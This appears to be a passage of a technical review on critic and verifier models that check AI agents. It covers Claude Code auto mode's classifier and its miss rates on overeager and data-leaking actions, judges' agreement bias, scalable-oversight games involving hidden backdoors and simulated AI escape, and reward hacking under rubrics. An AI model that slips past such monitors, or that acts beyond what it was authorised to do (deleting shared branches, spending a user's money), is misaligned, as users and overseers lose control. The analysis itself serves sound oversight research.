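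The checker can be weaker than the agent it checks. Claude Code's auto mode launched with support for sessions on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The documentation Simon Willison quoted at the time says the classifier, which acts as the checker, ran on Sonnet 4.6 even when the session used a different model. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier, while the session may use an Opus or Fable model.

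Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks actions in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions are allowed at this stage. If the output is yes, the same model gets the same input again and reasons before deciding.

Anthropic measured the critic's errors on three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting branches on a shared server after a vague request to clean up old ones.

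| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed | Data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. Based on these figures, it released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it, but also about 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the data leaks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

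The 17% is probably 9 of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30%. Anthropic found these actions in sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might miss a larger share of those.

Overall accuracy would be misleading here because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At its error rates for overeager actions, auto mode would stop about 8 of the 10 and block about 40 harmless ones. Its accuracy would be 99.6%, lower than the 99.9% achieved by allowing every action.

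Giving the critic more context seems to improve its judgment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave its classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

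The same August 2026 article compares auto mode with human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

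This is strong evidence that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people who click through dozens of requests, though the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. The test didn't compare auto mode with careful review, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems. It also covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones auto mode or the testers would have blocked.

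Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

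In the experiment, adding the human check to auto mode would have helped very little, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through.

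## Why wrong steps are accepted

Even the best critics in the step-level tests accepted about a fifth of the wrong steps. A critic may mistake fluent writing for good reasoning, lean towards approval regardless of the step, or make the same error as the worker. Its input may also lack the fact that would expose the error. These causes need different remedies, and a larger critic helps with only some of them.

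### Steps that read well and are wrong

The best-documented losses in accuracy come from SpecReason, in which a large model grades a small model's reasoning steps from 0 to 9, but these losses are disputed. Pan and colleagues reported that the system was 0.4 to 9.0% more accurate than the large model alone. But when Liu and He reran it with a 1.5-billion-parameter worker and a 32-billion-parameter critic, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 68.5% to 38.3%.

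That result used a threshold of 7. Accepting only steps with the top grade of 9 brought accuracy back to 60.2%, but the system ran at 0.82 times the speed of the large model alone. Accuracy also fell on the other four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science and code, and on all five with a second pair of models.

*SSR* includes a third test, so there are three sets of AIME 2024 results to compare with Pan and colleagues' claim:

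| Test | Critic | Limit on length (tokens) | Large model alone | Threshold 7 | Threshold 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SSR* | QwQ-32B | 8,192 | 38.9% | 32.2% | 47.8% |
| Liu and He | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 32,000 | 68.5% | 38.3% | 60.2% |
| Liu and He | Qwen3-32B | 37,000 | 80.2% | 40.2% | 69.4% |

At a threshold of 7, SpecReason scores between 32% and 40% in every row, while the large model's score on its own doubles across the rows. Pan and colleagues reported 39.3% for SpecReason on a subset of AIME problems.

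The length limit probably explains much of that. Full solutions to AIME problems often exceed 10,000 tokens, according to *SSR*, so a limit of 8,192 cuts the large model off before it finishes. Pan and colleagues used the same limit and attribute their gains mainly to the small model's terser steps. With one pair of models, SpecReason's lead on AIME fell from 16.2% at 4,096 tokens to 4.7% at 8,192. Liu and He allowed about four times as many tokens as that, and found SpecReason far behind.

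The models differ too. Pan and colleagues found that weaker critics needed a stricter threshold. With a distilled 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the critic, they raised the threshold until the small model wrote only 23% of the steps, compared with 41% in their main test. Liu and He used thresholds of 7 and 9 with critics for which Pan and colleagues had never tuned the threshold, which is a bit unfair to SpecReason. But 9 is the highest grade, and at that threshold the system still lost 8 points on AIME with one pair of models and 11 with the other.

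Results from *SSR* and from Pan and colleagues still conflict. Pan and colleagues reported gains of 1.3 to 3.6% for one pair of models. *SSR* used the same pair and the same length limit as one of their tests, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.3% to 76.0% at a threshold of 7. The length limit matters less on MATH-500 because the problems are easier. *SSR* used a reimplementation, and the wording of the grading question could explain much of the gap, given how much wording mattered in Vanguard's tests.

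Everyone who reports accuracy losses with SpecReason was proposing a rival system and had little reason to tune SpecReason carefully. *DREAM-R* (2026), for example, found that SpecReason lost accuracy with models that read images. Still, the losses are large and consistent, and anyone who lets the large model finish its answers should expect some.

Liu and He argue that grading steps for usefulness favors fluent but wrong ones, which then misdirect everything after them. A drop in final accuracy can't prove this, since they didn't label the accepted steps as right or wrong. Perhaps accuracy drops instead because the small model's terse style makes the large model check its work less, even when no single step is wrong.

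The best evidence reported comes from a test that kept the same worker but changed the check. ConfSpec's check compares each drafted step with the large model's own version. With this check, accuracy on AIME was 68.8%, the same as for the large model alone, at 1.73 times the speed. So the 1.5-billion-parameter worker can draft usable steps if a reliable check filters them.

The comparison only works with a competent judge. When the small model made every comparison, accuracy dropped to 35.9%, lower than SpecReason's. Accepting the small model's verdict only when its confidence was at least 0.8 gave 49.4% accuracy, and raising the threshold to 0.9 gave 68.8%. Another drawback is that the large model has to write every step, and the speedup comes from writing them in parallel.

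Something similar happens with single tokens, where no critic reads the text. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) tested five rules that accept more drafted tokens than exact speculative decoding does. With a 20-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 79% under the exact rule and between 39% and 69% under the looser ones. The looser rules also tended to make answers longer, which used up some of the time they were meant to save. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the margins of error are about 14 points either way, but the 40-point drop under the worst rule is well outside them.

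Text written to please a judge can mislead it as well.

### A tendency to approve

Judges approve bad work even when they don't see the worker's words, so persuasive writing can't be the whole explanation. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on about 1,300 runs by agents using websites and desktop software. The judges saw the screenshots and actions but none of the agent's own text. They labelled each run a success, partial success or failure, and only "success" counted as acceptance.

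The table shows some of the 14 judges. In the last two columns, each judge first wrote down what a good run should look like.

| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted | Successful, expectations first | Failed, expectations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 66% | 90% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 60% | 92% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 49% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 45% | 88% | 24% |
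| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 36% | 87% | 22% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% | 22% | 85% | 13% |

These judges often accepted bad runs but rarely rejected good ones, a pattern Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. Confusion alone would produce both errors about equally often. In one example, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for the product and added the first result to the cart, without sorting by price or checking out. The judge labeled the run a success and generated reasons to support that verdict.

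The bias persisted when the judge and the agent came from different model families. It was worse for weaker judges and for runs by stronger agents, which is mildly encouraging for a system with a small worker and a large critic. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts barely helped. On the website tasks, it raised the share of failed runs that one judge caught from 47% to 48%.

The same judge caught 47% of the failed website runs when it could answer "partial success", but only 36% when it had to choose between success and failure. DualSpec's critic also has only two choices, though its threshold gives it some protection. If a bias towards "Yes" raises the margin by the same amount on every draft, a higher threshold cancels it. But no threshold can reject a wrong draft that scores as high as the right ones without rejecting those too.

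Andrade and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from earlier training, including training on human approval, which may teach a model to confuse what is true with what satisfies a rater. They didn't test this explanation. Judges also don't always lean towards approval. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges using written criteria tended to score work lower than human raters did.

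In the remedy in the last two columns, the model first sees only the task and a little context, such as the opening screenshot, and describes how a good run would go. It then judges the actual run against that description. BlackSwan similarly has the model commit to a written list of possible faults before it looks at the evidence.

The two-stage judge also helped agents while they worked. On VisualWebArena, the website benchmark, an agent completed 45% of tasks alone, 46% with feedback from an ordinary judge and 54% with feedback from the two-stage judge. On a robot task, the ordinary judge lowered the success rate from 24% to 16%, while the two-stage judge raised it to 32%.

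The stricter judge wrongly objected to the agent's work in 7.4% of the website tasks, but this turned a success into a failure in only 0.8%. The others still ended well, usually after some extra checking. This is some of the better evidence that false rejections add time more than they reduce accuracy. The added time isn't trivial, since the agent with the two-stage judge used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone. To save some of that time, a critic like DualSpec's could write its expectations once per task and reuse them at every step.

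### Mistakes that the worker and the critic share

Suppose two judges each accept 30% of wrong drafts. If their errors are independent, only 9% of wrong drafts get past both. If they make exactly the same errors, 30% do, and the second judge catches nothing the first one missed. Similarly, a critic is less likely to notice a worker's mistake if it would have made the same mistake itself.

Models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so errors seem to become more alike as models improve. However, the measure treats all wrong answers as equally plausible, so some of the overlap may only mean that good models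 choose the same nearly correct answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) concludes that the similarity between capable models undermines AI oversight.

Using a different kind of critic may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares ordinary language models with Jev, Vanguard's judge. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort. A second specialised judge, from another company and built on another model, showed much the same pattern. Passing doubtful cases from one judge to another therefore gained little.

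*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists several possible reasons why judges make the same mistakes, such as shared training and overly literal reading, but can't distinguish between them. Another possible reason is that the human raters disagree, which makes the reference label doubtful. All the judges can then appear wrong even if none of them is. The same could happen with Mind2Web and AndroidControl, which record only one action for each step.

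*ODAR* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds a small benefit from combining models from different developers. In its system, GPT-5.1 gives quick answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks them or works on the harder questions. Accuracy fell by 1.8% when GPT-5.1 did both jobs. But the paper attributes 66 of the 100 failures it examined to gaps in the models' knowledge or reasoning, and only 12 to faulty verification.

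The overlap should be greatest when a model judges its own work. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) has a 70B-parameter model check its own solutions. On MATH-500, the model accepted all 385 of its correct solutions and 100 of its 115 wrong ones. On AIME 2024, it accepted 19 of 23 wrong ones. An 8B model accepted only 70 of its 205 wrong solutions on MATH-500, probably because a weak model's mistakes are easier to see. Without a second model of equal strength judging the same solutions, we can't tell how much the 70B model's acceptance of wrong solutions depends on their being its own.

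DualSpec comes close to this arrangement when it opens pages, since the large model usually judges its own draft, without reasoning at either stage. The model has the same weights and nearly the same context both times, so if it overlooked something in the search results when it picked a link, it will probably overlook it again when it judges the draft.

This may not hurt DualSpec much. When Zhong and colleagues tested one kind of action at a time, letting the large model choose pages without reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. If these drafts are about as good as the choices the large model makes after reasoning, a critic that accepts them with little scrutiny does little harm. It would do more harm with a weaker model, or on tasks where picking the right link takes some thought.

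### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A worker can propose the right action for a bad reason. A critic that recognises the action as right will tend to accept the draft, and the bad reason enters the context along with the action.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) estimates how often small models reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and wrote out their steps. Three larger models then scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani counted an answer's reasoning as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this standard, 50% to 69% of the right answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model.

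That range is probably too high. On the grade-school maths problems, 55% of right answers supposedly came from flawed reasoning, but a real mistake in one step of the arithmetic normally makes the answer wrong.

The cut-off is also strict, since one partly flawed step out of two is enough to fail an answer. The judges agreed with each other reasonably well, but they were language models too and could have shared a bias toward finding faults. The problem is real, but its true rate is probably lower than these figures.

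Critics also accept incomplete reasoning. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) uses one model to check whether a solution justifies its answer. People inspected the 17 solutions on which its verdict differed from GPT-5.4's and found that the checker had accepted ten that left out an important step. Most of the ten used a technique that could plausibly have led to a proof, so the checker seems to have given credit for a promising plan.

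Scoring a critic by final answers hides the wrong steps it accepts and can penalise a good critic. Suppose a shopping agent has to find the cheapest item and picks the first search result without comparing prices. If that result happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark counts the run as a success, and a judge that objected to the missing comparison is marked wrong. Andrade and colleagues found that such cases partly explain why their two-stage judge accepted fewer successful runs.

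*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a better way to test a critic. It inserts known errors into valid reasoning about software vulnerabilities and checks whether the judge finds them. Anyone running a system like DualSpec could do the same with old runs, for example by swapping the poet's two towns in a draft's reasoning while leaving the query unchanged.

Advani tested three remedies on the worker models. Supplying relevant facts raised the reasoning scores by 0.41 standard deviations on average, though a real search engine would help less because these facts were already known to be relevant. Asking the models to criticise their own reasoning lowered the scores by 0.14 standard deviations, and telling them to verify each step as they went lowered them by 0.15, apparently because the models invented new mistakes while looking for existing ones. Those two results may not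 hold for models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Facts the critic can't see

In the tests of Vanguard without screenshots, the experimenters withheld information from the critic on purpose, but a critic can also miss information in ordinary runs. When a deep research agent opens a page, a language model typically reads it and returns a summary of what the agent asked for. If the agent asked which town the poet was associated with, the summary may name only one of the two towns, and the critic then has no way to learn about the other.

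DualSpec also prompts the critic to review the recent steps. If the agent read the decisive page many steps earlier and the software no longer includes it in the prompt, the critic can miss that the draft contradicts it.

Even a perfectly calibrated critic can accept wrong drafts when it can't see the mistake. Suppose 80% of the worker's drafts are right, and the critic has no evidence about whether this one is. The calibrated score is 0.80, a log-odds margin of 1.39. With a threshold of 1, the draft passes, and so does every other draft whose mistake the critic can't see. A more accurate worker raises this score, so these mistakes pass more easily.

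In one of Andrade and colleagues' examples, the judge approved an agent's answer that nothing in the run supported. DualSpec's prompt guards against this only in the final answer.

One remedy is to let the critic answer "unknown". *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) does this for a model that compares conflicting claims from different solutions to a problem. If the problem doesn't establish a fact that the comparison needs, the model must answer "unknown", and the system then leaves the solution alone. For a critic that controls an agent's actions, "unknown" would have to trigger something else. Sending the step to the large model isn't enough, because the large model reads the same incomplete context. It helps only if the large model looks for the missing information first, as the critics that investigate before judging do.

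### How errors add up

In the example of 1,000 drafts, the critic accepted 60 wrong ones, or 6% of all steps. If errors are independent, the chance that a run of n steps has no accepted errors is 0.94ⁿ, which is 54% for 10 steps, 29% for 20 and 5% for 50. For 90% of 20-step runs to have no accepted errors, the rate would have to be about 0.5%.

The fallback also makes mistakes. If the large model gets 10% of its rewrites wrong, another 2.2% of steps are wrong, and only 18% of 20-step runs have no errors.

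Errors aren't independent, since some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of the runs are on easy questions and have no errors, and the other half have an error rate of 12% per step. The average error rate is still 6%, but 54% of the 20-step runs are now free of errors instead of 29%. Only 8% of the runs on hard questions are free of errors.

A wrong step doesn't have to ruin a run, either. Say that after an error, each later step has some fixed chance r of putting the run back on track. With e as the chance of a new error, the share of runs on track after n steps is

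r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With e = 6% and n = 20, this gives:

| Chance of repair at each later step | Runs on track after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 30% | 83% |

These rates are invented, but they show why people can disagree sharply about how much a lenient critic matters. Pan and colleagues expect models to repair many bad steps, since reasoning models often revise an earlier step with words like "Wait" or "Hmm". Liu and He think the large model may recover this way but the small one usually can't. The small model writes many of the steps in these systems, so it often has to recover after the critic accepts a bad step.

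According to Liu and He, accepted errors also slow the system down. The small model drafts later steps from a context that contains the error, so the critic rejects more of them, and the large model has to rewrite steps that would have been fine without the earlier error.

Wrong steps are most likely to be corrected when they produce visibly bad results. If a search query is badly worded, the results are irrelevant, and the agent can see that it needs to try again. But if the agent searches for the station in the wrong town, it finds a real station with a real architect. Each later step fits the one before, so neither the worker nor the critic has an obvious reason to go back. The only contradiction is with the page about the poet, which is further back in the transcript after every step.

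The timing of an error also matters. In mathematics, the first steps usually set the plan. When Pan and colleagues had the large model write the first 40 steps of each AIME solution, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 37.3%, while the time taken rose by 8%. Huang and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a search agent's early mistakes do little harm. They can both be right, because an agent can easily recover from an early exploratory query, while an early decision about which town to research affects everything that follows.

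## Limits of supervision by a stronger model

A better critic would catch more of these errors, but some limits are inherent in using a stronger model to check a weaker one. The method works best when the critic is clearly more capable than the model it checks, and every improvement in that model narrows the gap.

### When the worker catches up

A critic that accepts 90% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones stops 140 wrong drafts in every 1,000 if the worker is right 80% of the time. If the worker is right 95% of the time, the critic stops only 35 wrong drafts and still rejects 95 correct ones, so almost three-quarters of the rewrites are unnecessary.

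A critic is unlikely to spot a stronger worker's mistakes as easily as a weaker one's. Zhou and colleagues found that critics miss more wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's.

If the critic's false acceptance rate rises to 70%, it stops only 15 of the better worker's 50 wrong drafts. If the large model gets 90% of its rewrites right, it fixes 13 or 14 of those, but it also replaces 9 or 10 of the 95 right drafts that the critic rejects with wrong ones. In total, the system rewrites 110 steps and ends up with about four fewer errors.

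The effect on speed depends on why the worker got better. A worker that is more accurate but equally fast saves more time because the critic accepts more of its drafts, whereas a larger worker also takes longer to write each draft. In the earlier timing example, the worker drafted in 1 second and a step took 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds for the large model alone. If a larger worker takes 3 seconds per draft and the critic accepts 95% of them, the average is 3.7 seconds, only slightly faster than using the large model for everything.

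Part of the loss in detection can come from the threshold. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared wrong maths answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model. For 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed. So anyone who changes DualSpec's worker should retune its threshold, τ, even if the critic stays the same.

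Rewriting also helps less as the two models get closer in ability. *ARBITRAGE* (Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) studied maths reasoning in which a process reward model decides which steps the large model rewrites. When the large model rewrote 70% of the steps, about 40% of all steps came out no better than the draft, so more than half of the rewrites were wasted. The same reward model judged both versions, so it may have missed some real improvements. Maheswaran and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether the large model would do better, instead of whether the draft was good enough. This made the system up to about twice as fast as earlier methods at the same accuracy.

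### Checking the strongest model

The strongest available model has no stronger model to supervise it. It can check itself, or another model of similar or lesser ability can check it.

Self-checking usually adds little. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from another model family. It also shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem, as Qwen3 did in 96% of its answers.

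*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) provides a counterexample from robotics, in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and also judged whether its own actions had succeeded. Of 264 actions that people had labelled as failures, it judged only 19 to be successes, fewer than any other critic in the test. But judging whether an action worked is easier than predicting whether it will work, and DualSpec's critic has to predict because it decides before the search runs.

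A model of similar size from another developer may be enough. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read an answer and measured how improbable it found the tokens:

exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t))

Here x is the question, y_t is token t of the answer, T is the number of tokens, and p is the second model's probability. A high value suggests an error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the average AUROC was 0.73, and it didn't depend on how much better the second model was at the test. On TriviaQA, which asks open questions, a stronger second model helped. One of the best results on MMLU, an AUROC of 0.90, came from Qwen-7B checking OLMo-7B. The two models are the same size, but Qwen was 16 points more accurate.

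Gorbett and Jana also asked the second model directly whether the answer was right, and this worked far worse. That is a little worrying for DualSpec, which asks its critic directly, but the second models they tested had at most 8 billion parameters.

When the checker is weaker, the results vary a lot with the task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something, such as hiding a backdoor in a program. They gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. A guard with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

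1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so equal ratings mean 50%, and a guard 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability. In debates, better judges did better, while better debaters were no harder to judge. With backdoors, the opponents' ratings rose much faster than the guards'.

From these trends they calculated how well supervision would work in a chain where each model oversees a slightly stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the chance that supervision succeeded at every step was 52% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10% for backdoors and 9% for a simulated AI escape. These odds are probably too pessimistic for a system like DualSpec, because the stronger player in these games was trying to win, whereas an ordinary worker isn't trying to fool its critic. They would be more relevant if the worker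 had learned to get drafts past the critic.

### Small critics for large workers

*Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual sizes by using an open model with 4 to 32 billion parameters to check the larger Claude-4 Sonnet. When Claude proposed an action that would change something, such as cancelling a flight, the critic commented on the proposal, and Claude then wrote the final action. The paper tested this on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and on UserBench, in which an agent recommends travel options that fit a user's preferences.

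| Critic | τ-bench: tasks solved | UserBench: score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 32.8 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 61.0% | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.2% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.3% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the job | 65.5% | 41.8 |

A critic can be useful without being the better agent. Even the smallest critic helped more than having Claude check itself. The gaps between neighbouring rows could easily be noise, since half of the τ-bench figure comes from just 50 airline tasks, but the order is the same on both benchmarks.

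The critic only compared actions with a written policy or the user's preferences, which takes much less skill than planning the whole conversation. It couldn't overrule Claude, so a mistaken objection did limited harm. The critic was meant to improve reliability rather than speed, because it adds time and cost to every step it reviews.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a weak model's criticism improves a stronger model's answers, as long as the criticism isn't misleading. Stronger models may also be quicker to act on bad advice. In *Opera* (2026), a critic helped stronger coding agents solve more tasks they had previously failed, but also made them fail more often on tasks they would otherwise have solved.

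A critic can also be too strong for the worker it advises. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes cases in which a 32B critic gave better advice on a story than an 8B critic, but the 8B writer followed less of it. The larger critic recommended a coordinated redesign, and the writer carried out only parts of it. DualSpec avoids this problem because the large model writes the replacement itself.

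### Deferring without a critic

A system can also use the worker's own uncertainty to decide when the large model takes over, without having any model review the draft action. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) had a small model reason and propose an action, then measured how improbable the action's tokens were under that model. If the average improbability was above a threshold, the large model reasoned from scratch and chose the action.

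They tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with Qwen3-80B as the worker and GPT-5.2 as the large model. The large model took about 15% of the steps:

| | Tasks completed | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 68.3% | $9 |
| Random deferral | 77.0% | $14 |
| Deferral when the worker is unsure | 80.8% | $16 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45 |

Using an uncertainty signal to decide when to defer to the large model matches the large model's performance at about a third of the cost. But random deferral comes close to the same result, and the uncertainty signal adds only 3.8 points, some of which could be chance. On MiniGrid, a simple maze task, the same pair completed 95% of tasks with the signal and 93% with random deferral, compared with 99% for GPT-5.2 alone.

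The signal separated good actions from bad ones, as labeled by GPT-5.2, with an AUROC of about 0.7. Uncertainty about the written reasoning was less informative. On ALFWorld, most deferrals came late in a task. Piatrashyn and colleagues think this is because the worker becomes less certain as its situation worsens, so the large model often helps a run recover rather than preventing the first mistake.

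This method needs the worker's token probabilities, and it was tested only with workers of at least 70 billion parameters because smaller ones did badly on these tasks. It also can't catch confident mistakes. A worker that has mixed up the poet's two towns may have low uncertainty about its query, which would then not trigger a request for help. In Gorbett and Jana's tests on MMLU, a model's uncertainty about its own answers had an average AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the second model's surprise. For OLMo-7B, its own uncertainty was no better than chance.

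### Why more attempts don't remove false acceptances

Without a large model to fall back on, a system can ask the worker to try again until the critic accepts something. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, a the share of right drafts the critic accepts, and f the share of wrong drafts it accepts. Each attempt produces an accepted right draft with probability pa and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The process stops at the first acceptance, so the share of accepted drafts that are right is

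pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts isn't in the formula. With a = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the accepted draft is right 75% of the time if p = 0.5, and 43% of the time if p = 0.2. Iyengar gives a version for a limited number of attempts, N. The chance of ending with a right draft is the expression above times 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pa + (1 − p)f is the chance that the critic accepts any one draft. For p = 0.2:

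| Attempts allowed | Right draft accepted | Wrong draft accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| 2 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 5 | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| 10 | 43% | 57% | 0.4% |

More attempts turn "nothing accepted" into answers, but most of those answers are wrong.

Retrying works less well when tasks differ in difficulty, as real tasks do. Suppose p, the weaker model's chance of producing a correct draft, is 0.8 on half the tasks and 0.2 on the other half. Of the first drafts the critic accepts, 75% are right. The tasks that need a second draft are mostly hard ones, so only 63% of accepted second drafts are right, and this falls to 45% for accepted fifth drafts.

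In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether it worked. Some weak models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries. When the harm from a faulty program was set at four times the benefit of a working one, five attempts or fewer was best for all four models in the main comparison, even without counting the compute used, and when the harm was set high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

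Lu and colleagues tested the same limit with language models as judges. Across 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted how much retrying helped, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the basic tests. The share that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weak models' accepted programs are more often faulty. These findings can both be true because weak models write far more wrong programs. If the tests pass every correct program, a model that is right 20% of the time and has 5% of its wrong programs accepted will have 83% of its accepted programs correct. For a model that is right 90% of the time and has 31% of its wrong programs accepted, the figure is 97%.

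Adding judges or using a stricter threshold helps only if it raises the ratio of a, the share of right answers accepted, to f, the share of wrong answers accepted. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and a majority vote over nine calls gave no real improvement over one call. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls added between 1.2 and 4.8 points. For 95% of accepted drafts to be right when 20% of all drafts are right (p = 0.2) and the critic accepts 90% of those (a = 0.9), it can accept at most 1.2% of the wrong drafts. The best critics in the step-level maths tests accepted 21% of the wrong ones.

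A worker that learns from the critic's comments can avoid this limit, because its later drafts may be better than its first. DualSpec's fallback avoids repeated attempts by the worker, but it doesn't correct drafts the critic has already accepted. Even if the large model never made a mistake, a fraction (1 − p)f of all steps would still be wrong, which is 15% at p = 0.5.

### Progress and permission

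DualSpec's critic checks whether the agent is making progress, but a step can make progress without the user having agreed to it. Suppose the town archive charges for the page about the railway station, and the agent has access to the user's payment card. Buying the page is a new, relevant step that is likely to answer the question, so the critic has no grounds under its prompt to reject it, even if the user would mind.

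A stronger critic isn't enough if its criteria are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to satisfy lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. Even with a strong verifier, judges who used the lists preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Most of the criteria rewarded including content, and they gave the verifier little basis for penalizing faults the lists left out.

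The large model is also the wrong fallback when permission is missing. It may write a better search query than the worker, but it has no more authority to spend the user's money. The user, or a rule the user has approved, has to authorize that step. DualSpec also doesn't check the large model's rewrites, so a harmful one would go through even if the critic's prompt covered harm.

### Training the worker on the critic's score

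The verification score would be convenient to train on, since the system already computes it for every draft and nobody has to label anything, but this training would reward every kind of draft that the critic wrongly accepts. In reinforcement learning, the worker would produce many drafts, and training would make the high-scoring ones more likely, including those that scored high because the critic missed an error.

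Random mistakes by the critic can do surprisingly little harm. If the reward is 1 for an accepted draft and 0 otherwise, our example critic gives right drafts an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3. The difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect critic, so in theory the worker learns about 60% as fast. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Other models were less robust, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

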